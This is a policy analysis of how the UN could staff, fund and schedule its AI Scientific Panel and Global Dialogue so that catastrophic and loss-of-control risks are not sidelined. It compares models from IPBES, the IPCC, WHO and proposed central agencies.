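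One argument for working through the UN is that the smaller groups leave out most of its members, which have no AI safety institute and no seat at the G7. For many of them, UN papers and briefings will be the main official account of these risks. Their votes will matter when governments review the Global Digital Compact, and their cooperation would matter in an outbreak or a cyberattack, which can start anywhere. Venues outside the UN are also unstable. The United States backed the first edition of Bengio's report but declined to back the second, and the summits shifted their focus from catastrophic risk to investment in little more than a year. The UN's support unit for the biological weapons treaty is weak, but it has existed since 2007.

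Both arguments are partly right, because they are about different decisions. UN staff have little influence over what the leading companies and their governments do about the most dangerous systems, and venues outside the UN reduce it further. UN staff have more influence over how seriously the other governments take the danger. In the outside venues, staff influence has moved to officials in London, at the OECD in Paris and perhaps soon in Shanghai, who answer to far fewer governments than UN staff do.

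## What arrangements could stop rivalry from sidelining catastrophic risk?

If most governments learn about catastrophic AI risk mainly through the UN, it matters who employs, pays and directs the staff who prepare its reports and meetings. Governments have already tried several staffing arrangements in their work on biodiversity, climate, health and weapons.

### One lead office or a shared secretariat

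A lead office has one head, who hires the staff and takes the blame when something goes wrong. In a shared secretariat, several agencies provide staff, and each can speak up for its own part of the subject. Four UN bodies share the Dialogue's secretariat.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments, combines the two models. In 2011 the governments designing it decided to give it a single administrative secretariat. They invited UNEP, UNESCO, the UN's food agency (FAO) and the UN Development Programme to propose jointly how to host the secretariat, according to a 2012 paper from IPBES. In January 2013 its Plenary, where member governments make decisions, asked UNEP to provide the secretariat and all four agencies to form a partnership. IPBES's *Collaborative partnership arrangement to establish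 an institutional link* describes how the agencies lend staff, give technical help, raise money together and report to each Plenary.

UNEP hosts the secretariat, but the staff answer only to the Plenary on policy and programme. A UNEP manager can therefore delay a purchase but has no authority to tell the staff what an assessment should cover.

*Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) examined how well IPBES works, using a survey of 195 people and interviews and group discussions with more than 110. Four UN agencies do different jobs for the platform. UNESCO hosts the unit that works with Indigenous and local knowledge, UNEP's conservation centre supports work on policy, UNDP runs a network that helps countries use the findings, and FAO provides contacts in farming, forestry and fishing. In the survey, 89 per cent agreed that the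 platform is scientifically independent and credible. Respondents complained that UNEP's purchasing and hiring systems caused delays and extra costs, and some wanted the agencies to coordinate better.

Most of those respondents work with IPBES, so the survey mainly measures whether insiders are satisfied. The agencies may also cooperate because the platform spends only $7 million to $8 million a year, which leaves little to fight over. AI attracts far more money and attention.

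An AI partnership modelled on the IPBES one would divide up the parts of the subject that agencies already want. The IPBES partnership suits nature because each partner has a reason to care about some part of it. ITU, UNESCO and ODET have no comparable stake in loss of control over AI, so an AI partnership would need at least one member whose main job is working on severe risk.

Both models have opponents. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to make ODET the sole secretariat. Campaign groups objected when the zero draft named only three bodies. The IPBES rule partly addresses the governments' objection, because it lets one office employ the staff without directing their work. But a host that controls promotions can still influence staff without giving them instructions.

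### Drafting staff who answer to the scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) goes further and divides its staff into two kinds. Its June 2012 rules put the Geneva secretariat in charge of meetings, the trust fund, travel and archives (IPCC, 2012). Separate technical support units help the scientists produce the reports and take on any other task required by their working group's co-chairs, who are scientists elected by governments.

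In Eco-Business' *IPCC expert on fighting to keep to the science*, the head of science in one unit explained that staff in Singapore and the Netherlands stay close to the working group's two co-chairs, do background research and collect statistics. These staff could easily influence a report's emphasis, but the co-chairs who direct them are scientists with no UN programme to protect.

The AI Panel's three drafting assistants already answer to the Panel on content. Adopting the climate model would add people and continuity, and the assistants would no longer have to follow the timetable of an office that has its own interest in the subject.

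The arrangement is weak because it depends on host countries, so one government can withdraw support from a third of the global effort. Governments contribute to the climate panel by hosting the units, and for the sixth assessment the hosts were France, Germany, Britain with India, and Japan, according to the IPCC. The United States had hosted a unit in each of the first five rounds. In February, The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Trump administration had ordered government scientists to stop work on the assessments. Kate Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a leader of one of the three working groups, missed a planning meeting in China. NASA also ended its contract with the American group that supported her, according to The Washington Post's *How Trump Could Be Derailing A Major Global Climate Report*.

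IPBES spreads this risk by paying about half the cost of each unit from its own fund. But it closes a unit six months after governments adopt the report, when ministries are just starting to use the findings. Stott and colleagues heard that some units also lost time because of short contracts and high turnover.

Giving scientists control over staff also leaves governments with plenty of power. *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (Hughes, 2024) describes how governments split over whether to time the next climate reports to suit the UN climate negotiations. They were due to settle the schedule in January 2024 but were still arguing in July. At IPBES, respondents said that line-by-line approval of summaries was becoming more adversarial. The AI Panel doesn't need governments' approval for its text, so staff working for its scientists would have more freedom than their climate counterparts.

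Developing countries have reason to object, because almost every climate support unit has been based in an industrialised country. The problem would be worse for AI, because the institute with the most experience of such reports is British, and China might not trust it to run the UN Panel's drafting.

### Money that doesn't depend on donors

IPBES performs well as a scientific body, but voluntary funding has left its finances insecure. It relies on about 20 regular donors. Its income has ranged from $4 million to $7 million a year and will probably stay near the lower figure. One-off gifts and savings from the pandemic years left a reserve of around $10 million. If it spends $7.5 million a year and receives $4 million, the reserve will run out in just under three years. Stott and colleagues expect that to happen around 2028. The secretariat has one post for private fundraising, which was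 vacant for two years.

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that ODET's support for the UN's AI institutions would apparently also depend on voluntary money, including from technology companies, and that some experts feared for the institutions' independence.

The alternative is to pay for the staff from the UN's regular budget. If the Panel's staff and meetings cost $7.5 million a year, the same as IPBES, they would take about 0.2 per cent of the 2026 budget. The United States, at the maximum share of 22 per cent, would owe $1.65 million, and a country at the lowest rate, 0.001 per cent, would owe $75.

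Dues have a mixed record on severe risks. Members' dues pay for most of the chemical weapons organisation, which has 500 staff, and most of the unit that serves the biological weapons treaty, which has four. They give staff steadier funding, but governments still decide staff numbers and can pay late, as the UN's recent cuts show. Dues would help work on catastrophic risk mainly because they can pay for prevention, which has no results to show a donor.

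Governments that are cutting posts would object, as they did in 2025, and the United States would probably fight any new dues for the Panel. A cheaper compromise is to ask donors for multi-year gifts that they can't earmark. IPBES limits earmarking, and this independence from donors is one of the things that make its fundraising harder.

### A guaranteed place on the agenda

Severe risks would be harder to crowd out if governments had to discuss them. Governments could make these risks a permanent agenda item, or agree on events that would oblige someone to call a meeting.

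In 2008, members of the biodiversity treaty agreed on criteria for adding a "new and emerging issue" to their scientific agenda. From 2010 they argued about whether synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, met those criteria. In 2022 they dropped the question and agreed to scan the field regularly for new developments. Governments found this routine task easier to accept because the criteria, which they had to apply by consensus, had given them one more thing to disagree about.

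Governments have given the head of WHO the power to declare an international health emergency after hearing outside experts, even if the affected country disagrees. On 22 and 23 January 2020, the experts were split over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency. The head of WHO declared one on 30 January but couldn't make governments respond. An independent panel that governments had requested later concluded that most countries then wasted February.

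The Secretary-General already has a similar power. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, he may bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. Guterres did so over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the resolution that followed. A Secretary-General could use Article 99, without any new rule, if an AI system were helping people make weapons.

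A modest trigger could require the Dialogue's co-chairs to hold a meeting of governments within 30 days if 27 of the Panel's 40 members marked a thematic brief as urgent. Governments that let the phrase "early warnings" drop from the Panel's task might object to this as well, although the rule would oblige them only to listen. A permanent agenda item at each Dialogue would be easier to arrange, since the co-chairs could introduce it themselves, but delegates might soon treat it as a formality.

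### A new AI agency

The most ambitious answer to rivalry is a single organisation with authority over AI, or over its most dangerous uses. Drawing on the history of other fields, Cihon and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization as evidence that a central body can be powerful. Environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. A single body would also spare several agencies from competing for the same few machine learning specialists.

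They also found serious dangers in centralisation, including the long time it takes to create a central body. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. An AI treaty on the same schedule, starting at the Dialogue in May 2027, would take effect in 2038. Larger groups also tend to move more slowly. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent, though it also covered many other subjects.

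A single agency also gives lobbyists a single target. If it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try again. If it survives but does little, it can block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". They doubt that one organisation could have both strict rules and nearly universal membership. The Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

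The International Atomic Energy Agency is usually cited to show that a new international agency can be set up quickly. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 and it opened in 1957. But both superpowers wanted it, and its inspectors gained access to all declared nuclear material in most countries only after the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Cihon and colleagues themselves warn that the underlying problem may be geopolitical rather than structural, and the US government's rejection of centralised control of AI is consistent with this.

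In 2020, Cihon and colleagues advised watching how the scattered bodies developed before deciding whether to centralise. They suggested checking whether the bodies' rules conflicted, whether they worked together, and whether anyone filled the gaps. By late 2026 UN bodies had produced few binding AI rules that could conflict, and the Inter-Agency Working Group had coordinated some of their work, but the gap on loss of control remained. This is some evidence that the scattered system isn't organising itself around the most serious dangers, though governments might still not agree to a central body. The UN Chief Executives Board, one of the reviewers Cihon and colleagues suggested, consists of the heads of the organisations it would be judging.

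### Three proposals for the UN's own staff

Published plans for the Panel and the Dialogue differ most over who would do the staff work. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended four working groups of 15 to 20 experts, each supported by an established organisation. ITU would support the group on development goals, UNESCO the one on AI's impacts and the UN Development Programme the one on access. Britain's AI institute would support the group on capabilities and risks, including loss of control, on behalf of the network of national institutes.

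This plan uses the agencies' rivalry to divide the work, and fills the gap in the IPBES model by giving severe risk to a body that already specialises in it. Each working group would report on its own subject every six months, so severe risk would be covered regularly even if the other three groups ignored it. A group could also publish extra reports when its chair saw a need.

But Morse and colleagues would also have let governments rewrite the yearly report. A council of 40 elected member states could change it by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. If 27 members cared more about access than about loss of control, they could shorten the passage on control. Morse and colleagues accepted this because they thought governments were more likely to use a report they had approved.

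*Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Global Partners Digital, proposes that ODET serve as the secretariat and that a small council help it draft the Panel's yearly work plan and set the Dialogue's agenda. The council's seats would go to the human rights office, two other international agencies, academia and civil society. This would restrain ODET and give outsiders real influence over the agenda. But it would reserve a seat for human rights and none for catastrophic risk, which might have widened the difference that appeared at the first Dialogue.

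In January 2026, New York University's Center on International Cooperation published a third plan, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). It proposed a light secretariat that would handle only coordination and documents, leaving all scientific judgement to the Panel. A reference group of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners would monitor procedure. The plan also called for a common framework for testing the most advanced models, and for a paper from the Secretary-General on which body should do what, comparing a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory.

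| Plan | Who would do the staff work | Place for catastrophic risk | Governments' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement in 2026 | ODET's head coordinates the Panel's staff; four bodies share the Dialogue | Part of the Panel's yearly report; half a theme at the Dialogue | Approve the experts as one list; no say over the Panel's text |
| Morse and colleagues | ODET screens experts; four organisations each support a working group | A working group of its own | 27 of 40 states can change the yearly report |
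| ECNL and Global Partners Digital | ODET, with a small advisory council | None of its own | One of several groups with seats on the Panel |
| Camelli and de Mooij | A light secretariat without scientific tasks | A framework for testing advanced models | Negotiate the final roadmap |

Governments adopted none of these plans in full. In 2025 they rejected a council that could amend the report, and at the first Dialogue they didn't agree on a testing framework. The light secretariat is closest to what governments wanted. It would prevent staff from playing down a danger, but also from pressing for attention to one. Since no other body is responsible for loss of control, the subject could then come up only when a delegation raised it.

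### The case against stronger staff

All these arrangements assume that better-placed staff would improve matters, but there are good reasons to doubt this. International officials are hard to hold to account because voters can't remove them and even governments struggle to act on what they know, as ITU's record on its inspectors' recommendations shows. Staff with more money and security would be even harder to correct.

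Secretariats might also expand for their own benefit. When the market for carbon credits collapsed, the climate secretariat's staff wrote rules that few projects used. An office for catastrophic AI risk could likewise produce little-used guidelines and workshops, and its failure would be hard to show because the absence of a catastrophe would look like success.

Its staff would also gain from alarm. In 2009 WHO declared an influenza pandemic that proved milder than many people had feared. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to the benefit of vaccine makers, and Cihon and colleagues list the episode as a case of undue corporate influence. A committee of outside experts reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, but criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which had made the accusation hard to answer.

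The simplest objection is that governments won't allow it. They tightly limited UN staff's discretion when they negotiated resolution 79/325, so a plan that depends on giving staff more may be a waste of effort.

Some of these objections have practical replies. The incentive to exaggerate depends on who employs the staff. ITU's staff gain from talking about opportunities, so the present system already tends to push severe risks aside. United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting in New York warned scientific panels against both overstating and understating risks. They recommended making disagreements explicit and explaining the assumptions behind them. Morse and colleagues similarly wanted reports to include every credible position. Staff have less room to exaggerate in either direction if they must include opposing views.

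Openness about drafting is also a simple check on staff influence. IPBES publishes the comments on its drafts together with the authors' replies. If the AI Panel did this, governments could see whether a passage on engineered pathogens had been shortened between drafts and what reason its writers gave.

Expansion is harder to prevent. Governments could give the staff's mandate an end date, so that someone has to argue for renewing it. But an end date also helps governments that want the work to stop, and if renewal required consensus, a single government could end it. No arrangement fully overcomes governments' refusal, but several of these changes don't need their agreement. The Secretary-General can rearrange staff, the Panel can publish its drafts, and the Dialogue's co-chairs can choose its themes.

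### What each decision in 2027 can change

Guterres's successor should take office on 1 January 2027. Seven candidates were in the race in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026). Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the Charter has no rule for cases where the Security Council can't agree on a candidate.

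A new Secretary-General could quickly replace ODET's head, put someone else in charge of the Panel's support, assign drafters to the Panel's co-chairs all year round, or ask the disarmament office and WHO to lend specialists. New dues, however, would need the Assembly's vote. If the Panel again reports shortly before the Dialogue, its second report is due by early May, so a Secretary-General who arrives late will inherit the staff who are writing it.

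The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May, can put human oversight and safety in the same theme, or give severe risks their own session. One co-chair is South Korea's ambassador, and South Korea may be receptive because it hosted an AI safety summit in 2024. A sentence on catastrophic risk in the "common understandings" that the co-chairs must seek would carry more weight than one in their summary. It would still not be binding, and a few determined delegations could keep it out.

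Governments could make the most changes at the review of the Global Digital Compact. Besides deciding whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, they could give the Panel an early-warning task, name a lead office, require an agenda item on severe risks or move the staff onto the regular budget. Chatham House expects the review in 2028, which is possible because the Assembly session that opens in September 2027 runs for a year. The Assembly normally settles each year's budget in late December, so a decision in spring 2028 might not fund any posts until 2029 unless governments agreed to extra spending during the year. The current Panel members' terms end in February 2029, so if governments are slow, the Secretary-General will choose the next 40 experts before anyone knows which staff will support them.
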